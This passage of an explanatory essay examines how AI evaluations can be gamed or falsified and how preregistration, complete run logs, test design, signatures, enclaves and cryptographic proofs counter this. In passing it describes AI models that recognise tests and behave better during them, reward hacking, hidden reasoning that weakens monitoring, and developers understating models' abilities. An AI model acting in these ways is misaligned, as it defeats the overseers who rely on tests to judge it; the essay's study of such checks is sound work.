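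Arena is right that the identical copies don't show a large effect. Their scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation was 10 or 11 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But the same figures imply that the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would initially score about 20 points too high. If the site counts old and new votes together, halving that error takes as many new votes as the chosen model already had.

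New votes don't solve every problem. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that Arena's first public reply ignored the main issue: companies could hide their other scores, which would have shown how good their models usually were. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard. If they can't, choosing the variant that voters like best doesn't help them, even when it really is better.

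Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena announced a milder plan. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

Without such records, an outsider can still estimate how much hidden testing a published lead could survive. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates this for another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen count the 27 variants as equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are.

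Hidden testing was a secondary problem on that leaderboard. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different companies, 391 were too small to distinguish from chance even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The third-placed model's lead was large enough, but it would no longer be distinguishable from chance if the company had tried three or more variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, one of the top leads remained distinguishable from chance under every correction for 27 variants. Readers can therefore avoid most of the error by ignoring small leads, even if they don't know how many variants anyone tested.

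### Registering tests in advance

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before running a test. The plan states what they will measure, how many runs they will make and how they will interpret the results. This prevents them from choosing the most convenient measure or analysis afterwards.

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan (2024) describes how OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon and reported no significant effect. OpenAI had treated five parts of the work as separate hypotheses, which called for a stricter standard of significance. Chan argues that the parts belonged to one task and that their combined effect was significant. A registered plan would have shown which analysis OpenAI had chosen before it saw the data.

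*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to say what results would have changed their conclusions. It gives full credit only if they also say whether they registered those interpretations beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

Psychology provides evidence that selective reporting is a problem and that preregistration helps. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the repetitions' effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This would be expected if preregistration reduces selective reporting, although researchers who choose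 to preregister may also differ in other ways.

The obvious way to cheat is to run the test first and register it later. With human participants this is slow and expensive, but Vaccaro notes that another run with an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. To show how much choice this gives researchers, she tested language models for a common human bias under 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. The results ranged from a strong bias to a strong bias in the opposite direction. Her proposed registration form therefore asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, but it relies on honest answers.

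*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses a stronger safeguard. Its researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026, then tested six models released after that date, so they could not have tried the experiment on those models in advance. An outside evaluator can use this method, but a developer can't use it to reassure others about its own model, because the developer has access to the model long before release.

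Registration also doesn't ensure that anyone publishes the results. Dai and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results to US authorities in 2018 and 2019, which found that only 40.9% did so within the one-year limit. They also mention that Merck delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. A register still helps because it lets outsiders see which results are missing, but someone has to penalise the sponsors who don't report.

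### Keeping a complete log of runs

A complete log records every run, including failures and abandoned attempts. Readers can use the number of runs to correct a best-of-ten score, and they can usually get the average of all ten, which is better. The log also meets the condition under which Dai and colleagues' sender loses nothing, which is that the receiver knows how many results there are. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) shows that researchers can keep such records. Its log contains 147 changes to the original plan, every negative result and four faulty runs that the researchers stopped and redid.

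A developer that keeps its own log can leave things out. It could try a test on an unlogged copy of its model and log only the attempts it expects to succeed. A log is more reliable when someone else controls access to the test. Arena, for example, could count every variant companies submitted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies keep safety test questions under controlled access, which would make unlogged practice on the same questions much harder. It also recommends independent evaluation, since registration and better statistics don't remove the developer's interest in the result.

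Even a complete count may not be enough. Yang and Chen note that their correction assumes a company fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. If it used early scores to design later variants, the number of variants understates how much it adapted to the test. They suggest either publishing the results for all candidates or choosing the winner and then scoring it on new data. In the earlier example, a developer could pick the best of ten runs and publish the score of an eleventh, which would average 50 again. The developer must not be able to repeat the eleventh run in secret, so this method too works best when someone else does the run.

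## Designing tests that the tested party can falsify

An independent body that runs a test once and publishes the result can still get a misleading answer, because the developer usually supplies what is tested. Falsification means altering what goes into a test so that the result is better than the truth. The test then produces a genuine score for something other than what customers will use.

Car makers have falsified emissions tests. In the United States, manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and retests some vehicles. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, quote a Justice Department description of "defeat devices", software that makes a vehicle meet emissions standards during a test but controls its emissions less effectively the rest of the time. Volkswagen admitted in 2015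 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained such software. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it poses a similar problem.

Perez-Richet and Skreta work out which test a regulator should choose if it expects falsification. A designer who shares the regulator's aims publicly commits to a test. The sender, who knows how the test works, can secretly alter the input at a cost. The regulator sees only the result and then approves or refuses.

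### A pass mark above the true standard

In this model, a product's quality s is the amount the regulator gains by approving it. The regulator therefore wants to approve products with quality of 0 or above, which count as compliant, and refuse the rest. Approval is worth 1 to the sender whether or not the product is compliant. Presenting a product of quality s as one of quality t costs the sender γc(t|s), where c rises with the distance between s and t, and γ scales the cost.

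In the paper's main example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2, and c = |t − s| ÷ (1 + |t − s|), so raising the measured quality by 1 costs γ/2 and raising it by 2 costs 2γ/3. The average quality is −0.5, so a regulator with no information refuses every product and gets 0. A regulator that knew every product's quality would get 0.4 on average.

Suppose γ = 2 and the test passes everything measured at 0 or above. A product at −1 can reach 0 at a cost of 2 × ½ = 1, which is what approval is worth, so every product above −1 passes. A third of the products that pass are noncompliant, and the regulator's average payoff is 0.3.

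Now suppose the designer raises the pass mark to 1. A sender whose product is at 0 would have to spend 1 to reach it, and one with a worse product would have to spend more, so no sender with a noncompliant product gains by trying. Senders with products between 0 and 1 can reach the mark for less than 1, so they falsify and pass. The regulator approves every compliant product and no others, and averages the full 0.4.

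The pass mark is stricter than the regulator's real standard, and falsification by decent products cancels out the extra strictness. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test must rely on it. This is unusual in economics, because in many design problems any outcome that people reach by lying can also be reached under a rule that makes honesty worthwhile, so economists can ignore lying.

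*Supplement to Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives an example in which a test works only because one sender falsifies it. A product's quality is −3, 1 or 3, and falsifying costs a fifth of the distance between the true quality and the imitated one. If the test passes both 1 and 3, the sender of a −3 product can pass it off as a 1 for 0.8, which is worth paying. If the test passes only 3, falsifying a −3 costs 1.2, which is too much, but the sender of a 1 can still pass it off as a 3 for 0.4. The regulator therefore makes no mistakes under the second test, but it relies on the sender of the middle product to lie, because a test that passed that product honestly would make it worthwhile to falsify the worst one.

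### What the best test gives up as falsification gets cheaper

Once γ falls below 1.5, even a pass mark at the top of the scale doesn't keep out every noncompliant product. The designer can then discourage falsification by giving products below the mark a small chance of passing without it. At γ = 1.3, the sender of a product at −1 can falsify its result to 2 at a cost of 1.3 × ¾ = 0.975, which leaves a gain of 0.025. If the test passes the product 2.5% of the time without falsification, the sender has no reason to falsify, and the regulator approves the product occasionally instead of every time.

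At γ = 1, the best test passes the top products only 80% of the time. If a product measured at 2 always passed, even one at −3 would gain by falsifying, so the test would have to give every product some chance of passing. A product at −2 would have to spend 0.8 to be measured at 2, so with a pass rate of 80%, products at −2 or below gain nothing by falsifying and the test can give them no chance. The cutoff is −2 because products between −2 and 2 have an average quality of zero. Raising all their chances equally would gain the regulator nothing and would also require passing some products below −2.

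The paper's formulas give these results:

| γ | Pass mark | Compliant products approved | Noncompliant products approved | Average spending on falsification per compliant product | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 2.6% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The careful design helps the regulator most in the last row, where γ = 1. There, a test that passed everything measured at 0 or above would not help the regulator at all, because so many noncompliant products would reach 0 that a pass would no longer be worth acting on.

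Cheaper falsification never helps the regulator, but it can help or hurt senders. As γ falls from 2 to 1.5, the sender's payoff after costs, averaged over all products, drops from 0.28 to 0.13 because compliant products have to reach a higher mark. The payoff rises to 0.20 at γ = 1.25, since the mark can't go any higher and reaching it gets cheaper. It then falls to 0.16 at γ = 1, as the test starts failing good products.

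These results assume that one large falsification never costs more than two smaller ones that cover the same distance. Kartik's squared lying cost violates this assumption. A high pass mark is useful only if costs also rise with distance. If software can produce every reading equally easily, a noncompliant product can reach a high mark at the same cost as a low one, so raising the mark achieves nothing. Writing a defeat device probably comes close to this case, although the penalty for a large discrepancy may be heavier than for a small one.

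### A noisy test for the approval game

In the approval game, a safe model's record is already as good as possible, so the regulator can't demand a better one. It can still randomize the test's results. Suppose a test passes a safe-looking input with probability a and an unsafe-looking one with probability b. An unsafe developer gets a − k on average by forging and b by being honest, so it stays honest if b is at least a − k.

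The regulator's average payoff is then 0.5a − 2b. When a is at most k, b can be zero, so the payoff is 0.5a, which is highest at a = k. Above k, the regulator gains 0.005 on safe models for each 0.01 it adds to a, but it must also raise b by 0.01, which loses 0.02 on unsafe ones. The best test therefore passes safe models with probability k and never passes unsafe ones, which gives the regulator 0.5k. Tests that tolerate some forgery do no better, since Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that with only two types the regulator can limit itself to tests that nobody falsifies.

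| Forging cost k | Safe models approved, with or without commitment | Unsafe models approved without commitment | Regulator's payoff without commitment | Regulator's payoff with a committed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 22.5% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.52 | 52% | 13% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.27 | 27% | about 7% | 0 | 0.135 |

Safe developers do equally well with or without commitment, and unsafe ones gained nothing on average from forging, so the regulator's gain leaves nobody worse off. In the equilibrium without commitment, the regulator also approves a share k of records, but it is willing to refuse the others only because a fifth of all records are forgeries. A regulator committed to the test keeps refusing records even after the forgeries have stopped.

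If 90% of models are safe, the best test is noisy in the other direction. The regulator's payoff is now 0.9a − 0.4b, so it gains when both probabilities rise by the same amount. The test should pass every safe model and let unsafe ones pass without forgery with probability 1 − k. The regulator's average payoff is then 0.5 + 0.4k, compared with 0.5 when every unsafe developer forges. At k = 0.27, the regulator would pass 73% of the models that the test has correctly identified as unsafe, which few regulators could defend in public.

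### What the commitment requires

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator needs to commit only to the test and can decide freely once it has the result. In the original approval game, where half of models are safe, a pass proves the model is safe, so the regulator wants to approve it. After a fail at k = 0.52, the probability that the model is safe is 0.48 ÷ 1.48, or about 0.32, so the regulator wants to refuse it.

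This works only if the regulator can't see the record behind the result. Since nobody forges, a good record that failed must belong to a safe model, and a regulator who saw the record would want to approve the model. Developers would come to expect this, and forging would become worthwhile again. An independent laboratory could draw the lots and report only "pass" or "fail", but it would have to withstand complaints from developers with genuine records, 73% of whom would fail at k = 0.27.

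Developers also must not be able to retake the test. A developer who has spent 0.52 on a forged record and can submit it twice has a 77% chance of passing at least once. To deter forgery when two attempts are allowed, the laboratory would have to cut a forged record's chance of passing on each attempt from 52% to 31%.

The regulator also has to know k, and overestimating it is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the regulator sets the pass rate at 52%, but new software has lowered k to 0.27. Every unsafe developer then forges, and a regulator that keeps trusting passes averages −0.78, far worse than if it refused everyone. If it had set the rate at 20%, it would have averaged 0.10 instead of the best possible 0.135. A regulator that expects k to fall should set the rate well below its current estimate of k.

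### When falsification is free

The committed test's payoff of 0.5k approaches zero as k does, and Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that no other design avoids this. If secret falsification costs nothing, every sender submits whichever input has the best chance of approval, so all products have the same chance. The result then carries no information, and the regulator can only act on its prior belief.

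A test can become informative again if the regulator can detect falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a regulator that observes how often a sender passes off bad products as good, but can't tell which products those are. If this regulator could commit to refusing every sender that falsifies at all, it would make no mistakes. If it can't commit to this, it can still benefit from a test with more than two grades.

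Consider a developer with many models, half of them safe, that sets its falsification policy before it knows which ones are unsafe. Falsifying is free, but the regulator sees the policy. One of Perez-Richet and Skreta's tests, with the numbers from the approval game, grades the models like this:

| | Top grade | Middle grade | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Unsafe model | 0% | 4.2% | 95.8% |

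If the developer is honest, 80% of models with the middle grade are safe, which is just enough for approval. If it falsifies even slightly, that share drops below 80% and the regulator refuses every model with the middle grade. Falsifying would get some unsafe models into the top grade, but the developer would lose at least as many approvals in the middle grade. If it falsified more than a quarter of its unsafe models, the regulator would refuse models with the top grade too. The developer therefore stays honest, and the regulator's average payoff is 0.417, out of a possible 0.5.

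The best test of this kind has a continuous range of passing grades, so that the developer loses another grade with each further bit of falsification. In this example, it raises the regulator's payoff to 0.449. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, with two types, such a test gives the regulator at least half the payoff it would get with full information, even when falsifying is free.

Real detection is less complete than this, since nobody announces a falsification policy. But evidence of falsification can still emerge, as it did in the Volkswagen case when researchers drove some of the cars with measuring equipment on board and found much higher emissions than in the laboratory. Tightening the laboratory limit would not have revealed that gap.

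### Giving manipulable data less weight

Many receivers choose how much to invest or how closely to supervise, rather than simply approving or refusing. For such decisions, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) recommends committing to give the data less weight than it seems to deserve, the same remedy as in the earlier example of padded safety documents.

The cut helps because a smaller reward leads developers to pad less. A slight cut barely reduces the reader's accuracy directly, because the original weight is already the most accurate one for the amount of padding developers do. The benefit is modest, however. When the stakes are thirty times the cost of padding, for example, commitment raises the share of the reader's uncertainty that length resolves from 10% to only 12%.

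Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that the damage in Frankel and Kartik's model comes entirely from the reader's ignorance of how good each sender is at gaming. A reader who knew this could subtract the exaggeration. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's own model, the regulator knows the cost of falsification exactly and sometimes still can't tell good products from bad ones.

### Pretraining loss as a speed limit for AI

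A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 concerns pretraining loss, a measure that developers might want to falsify. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then learns from rewards for solving tasks (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so a lower loss means a better model. Perplexity expresses the same measure on a different scale.

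On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should agree on safety limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that eight days later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits of this kind, with safeguards before each step up.

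*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), summarises Pachocki's reasons for using loss as a measure. Loss captures broad ability in a single number and doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before the potentially riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. Training compute, the usual alternative, has become less informative. Laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 used less.

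Outsiders also learned from the figures that loss had begun to fall faster. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

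Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, one of which is that developers could easily game it. A developer near the limit would want its model to look less capable, so it would falsify by making the loss worse.

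According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how training winds down, adding other training objectives, and letting the format of the test data differ from what the model has learned. Each can worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. A low score on an index of finished models' abilities would be harder to arrange, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately report false results, which auditors could more easily catch.

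If Kaplan is right about how much a developer must sacrifice to distort its loss figures, the theory suggests that a limit relying on unaudited figures is unlikely to work well. A stricter limit would help only if a large distortion required a much greater sacrifice than a small one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which it doesn't. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

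Anyone who inspected that model would notice the trick, so the deterrent to forging depends mainly on detection. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to train hidden abilities back into the model. They warn that some cases would be hard to judge, such as when a company switches to a different training objective and can claim good technical reasons. They also note that Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to adjudicate. Without an adjudicator, the expected penalty for gaming the limit is unclear.

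They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that developers could amend the standard as people found ways around it. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki's post acknowledges, including comparisons between companies and progress outside pretraining, but gaming isn't one of them.

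The figures the two companies have already published are less open to this suspicion, because no limit was in force and neither company had an obvious reason to make its loss look worse. The measure may become less reliable once crossing a limit has consequences, so its good record as a research tool is weak evidence of how it would perform in a rule.

Kaplan's preferred kind of measure has a similar weakness where it matters most, with the models a company keeps for internal use. Customers would notice if a company made its products worse, but they never see its internal models, so it could understate those models' abilities, for example by testing a weakened copy, without losing any sales. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while its best released model scored 179.4. Both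 companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who could test internal models directly. They could also check loss figures, which would answer part of Kaplan's objection.

His other objections would apply even if nobody cheated. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Ivanov estimates how much this matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity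 could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes there is some evidence for this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

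Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The protection this gives against falsification depends on how developers combine the measures. If a limit applied only when every measure crossed its threshold, a developer could escape it by falsifying the easiest one to distort, which is probably loss. If crossing any one threshold were enough, the developer would have to falsify every measure that had crossed, including those that are hard to distort.

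## Proving where evidence came from

Forgery also helps people incriminated by genuine recordings, who can claim that the recordings are fake once everyone knows that convincing fakes are easy to make. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

Lawyers have already tried to discredit evidence by suggesting it was deepfaked. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) mentions a lawyer who made this claim about the prosecution's evidence against a man charged over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes. An AI developer could make the same argument about a leaked test log.

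### Denial as an inference

Suppose 100 incriminating records are in circulation, 90 genuine and 10 forged, and everyone they incriminate denies them. Because everyone denies the records, a denial carries no information, and the probability that a given record is genuine is 0.9. If better software raises the number of forgeries to 60, that probability falls to 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6. This benefits the people in the 90 genuine records, although their denials are no more convincing than before. *The Generative AI Paradox* warns that societies may come to rationally discount all digital evidence in this way.

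A denial is more effective if the audience expects guilty people to admit what they did. If only 10 of the 90 would deny a genuine record, the probability that a denied record is genuine is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. That gives the other 80 a reason to deny too, and once they all do, the probability returns to 0.9. Denial therefore remains effective only if something deters most guilty people from using it, such as the backlash when a lie is exposed. Goldstein and Lohn point out that a politician can reduce this risk by leaving the denial to staff or anonymous supporters, though the denial will then get less attention.

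*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five survey experiments, run between 2020 and 2022, on how well such denials work. More than 15,000 American adults read a transcript or watched a video of a real political scandal, such as offensive remarks about race or gender. Some participants then saw the politician call the story misleading or a deepfake and complain that nobody can know what is true any more. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

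In one of the studies, 44% of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the false claim that it was misinformation. The claim helped politicians more than silence or an apology did, even among supporters of the other party. When people watched the scandal on video, the claim made no detectable difference in most cases.

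That contrast fits the inference, since in those years anyone could type a false transcript but few could fake a video. Video may also be more vivid, in which case it would keep some of its force even if it became easy to fake. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also predate today's video generators, so the reassuring result for video may be out of date. The most recent of the five studies suggested that false claims of deepfakes could become more effective as people learn about the technology.

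Disputing a video can help a defendant even if nobody believes the objection. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) considers defendants at the International Criminal Court who say that a video may be AI-generated. A defendant can raise this objection in one sentence, but answering it may require original files, platform records, laboratory analysis and expert witnesses. Dashti proposes that the party presenting the video first show where it came from. The objector would then have to give a concrete reason to doubt that particular video before the judges order further checks.

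Asking people why they deny that a video is real makes their denials more informative, because someone in a fabricated video can more often point to a real discrepancy than someone in a genuine one. Dashti would still keep the requirement light, since poor defendants can't afford experts and the court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof onto the accused.

### What signing does to unsigned evidence

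People can make genuine records provable instead of trying to detect fakes. A digital signature starts from a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Some cameras can sign a photograph as they take it. C2PA is an open standard for recording a file's origin and later edits, backed by camera makers and news organisations.

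A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this exact file. As Dashti notes, such a credential doesn't prove that the event happened as shown, that the camera was trustworthy or that nothing important lies outside the frame. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen unless it can recognise the screen. Signing mainly raises the production cost c again, because a forger has to steal a key or fool a device.

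It also changes what people should think of records without a signature. Take the 90 genuine records and 10 forgeries again, and suppose that forgers can't sign. If a share s of the genuine records carry signatures, an unsigned record is genuine with probability

90(1 − s) ÷ [90(1 − s) + 10]

| Genuine records with a signature | Probability that an unsigned record is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
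| 50% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.31 |

If 80% of genuine records are signed, for example, 18 genuine records and 10 forgeries are unsigned, so the probability that an unsigned record is genuine is 18 ÷ 28, or about 0.64. The regulator in the approval game needs a probability of 0.8, so it stops accepting unsigned records once more than 56% of genuine ones are signed.

The regulator gains from this. When 90% of models are safe and nobody can sign, it approves every record and gets an average payoff of 0.5. If 80% of safe developers sign and it approves only them, its average payoff rises to 0.72. Safe developers who can't sign lose out. Unsafe developers may respond by forging less, which lets the regulator approve a share k of unsigned records. At k = 0.27, a safe developer who can't sign has gone from certain approval to a 27% chance.

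When only half of models are safe, the regulator already approves just a share k of unsigned records, so developers who can't sign lose nothing when others do. Signing by others harms them most where receivers used to accept evidence readily.

A whistleblower with a leaked file is in a particularly weak position, because the key belongs to the company that the file incriminates. Legal protection may save the whistleblower's job, but it doesn't make the file more believable. To corroborate the file, the regulator could ask a second employee about details that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. A probability of 0.64 means odds of 1.8 to 1, and the regulator needs 4 to 1, so a passed check would convince it if genuine files pass at least 2.2 times as often as forgeries.

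A missing signature also means less when the sender could not have been expected to sign. Dashti argues that the lack of one can't disqualify evidence from war zones, where witnesses use ordinary phones and messaging apps strip out the data that shows a file's origin. In the formula, s is close to zero for these witnesses. But forgers can pose as them, so the court still has to look for corroboration.

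### Signed logs and trusted hardware

The simplest attestation for an AI evaluation is a test log signed by the developer. The signature proves that the developer issued the log and that nobody has changed it since, but the developer could have made up the results before signing. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) dismisses a provider's signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

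A developer that signs a log can't disown it later, which makes false results easier to penalize. Signatures could also help whistleblowers. If a developer's systems automatically signed every internal log, a leaked copy would carry the signature, and the developer couldn't plausibly call it a fake. Automatic signing would probably have to be required by a rule, because a developer that fears leaks has a reason to leave its internal logs unsigned.

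Trusted hardware provides evidence that the run took place. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, so even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. The chip holds a key that nobody can extract and uses it to sign hashes of the software inside the enclave.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for safety tests in which the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its questions. Both check that the enclave runs the agreed software, then send it their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, test program and questions. This statement then goes into a public log.

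The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Running the model in an Amazon enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was therefore 2.2 times as expensive as ordinary processors and 48 times as expensive as a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure for the graphics processor comparison is 21.7 times, but that leaves out the cost of the enclave. Speed was a bigger problem, at 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

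Memory limits also forced them to test a compressed version of the model, which answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Their protocol can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer could still submit a weakened copy.

If the hardware is sound, an attested result of this kind proves that a model with this hash, given these questions by this program, received this score. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. If the audit were repeated on hardware from different makers, someone faking the result would have to break every maker's enclave, but someone stealing the model or the questions would need to break only one.

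### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) without revealing them. The developer then proves that a model with those weights produced a given output from a given input. The checker can verify this without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

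Much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the product is a long sum. Many proof systems check such sums with a protocol called sumcheck. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the prover answers with a short formula, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a prover that started from a wrong total has only a tiny chance of passing.

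Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proof system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are far faster. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI. Solberg's Sable, a system for open models (*Sable*, 2026), and Song's FlashProve-Next appeared the same month. The table compares these systems with zkLLM, from 2024, using figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and from Solberg and Song. The hardware differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

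| System | Largest model or main test | Proving speed | Proof size | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 0.2 MB | one pass through the model |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | about 111 tokens per second | 19 MB | by default, one next token |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | a whole reply |
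| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 s for one proof | 8 MB | random samples of the computation |

Solberg reports that producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving 500 such test answers would cost $32. The overhead would be far too high for every customer's request, but $32 is trivial for a safety evaluation, at least for a model of this size. Long tests of AI agents on the largest models would cost much more.

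For evaluations, what a proof covers matters more than the resources needed to produce it. FlashProve's default proof shows that a single token was the model's most likely output after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That may be enough for a short multiple-choice question answered with one letter, but not for a long answer about making a weapon. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable's proofs cover every token, the random choices between likely tokens, and where the reply stops. FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, but Sable's proofs leak information about the model, and roughly 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

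The proofs in FlashProve and Sable also apply to a slightly modified version of the original model. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimal arithmetic, and its results can change with the hardware or the number of requests handled at once. A proof needs exact results, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of its main test model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof would apply to the model customers use only if the developer offered them the whole-number version.

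Song avoids this by leaving the original model in place and checking random parts of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, each check misses the problem half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This many checks are needed because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until one passed. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is only about 2⁻⁴¹. If only a tenth of the computation is wrong, the same protection takes 691 checks.

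By default, though, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This is a sensible compromise for Song's purpose of catching providers that save money by running a cheaper model. But a developer cheating on a safety test would want to change the answers, and changing a few words may be enough to turn a dangerous answer into a harmless one. Song says the system doesn't guard against small changes to the output.

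Checking only a sample of a computation can take very little compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to all the intermediate values of a computation and reveal only those along a path through the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method is less likely to catch a cheat on any single answer, but that may be acceptable when there are many answers to check and the penalty for cheating is heavy, because deterrence depends on the expected penalty dF.

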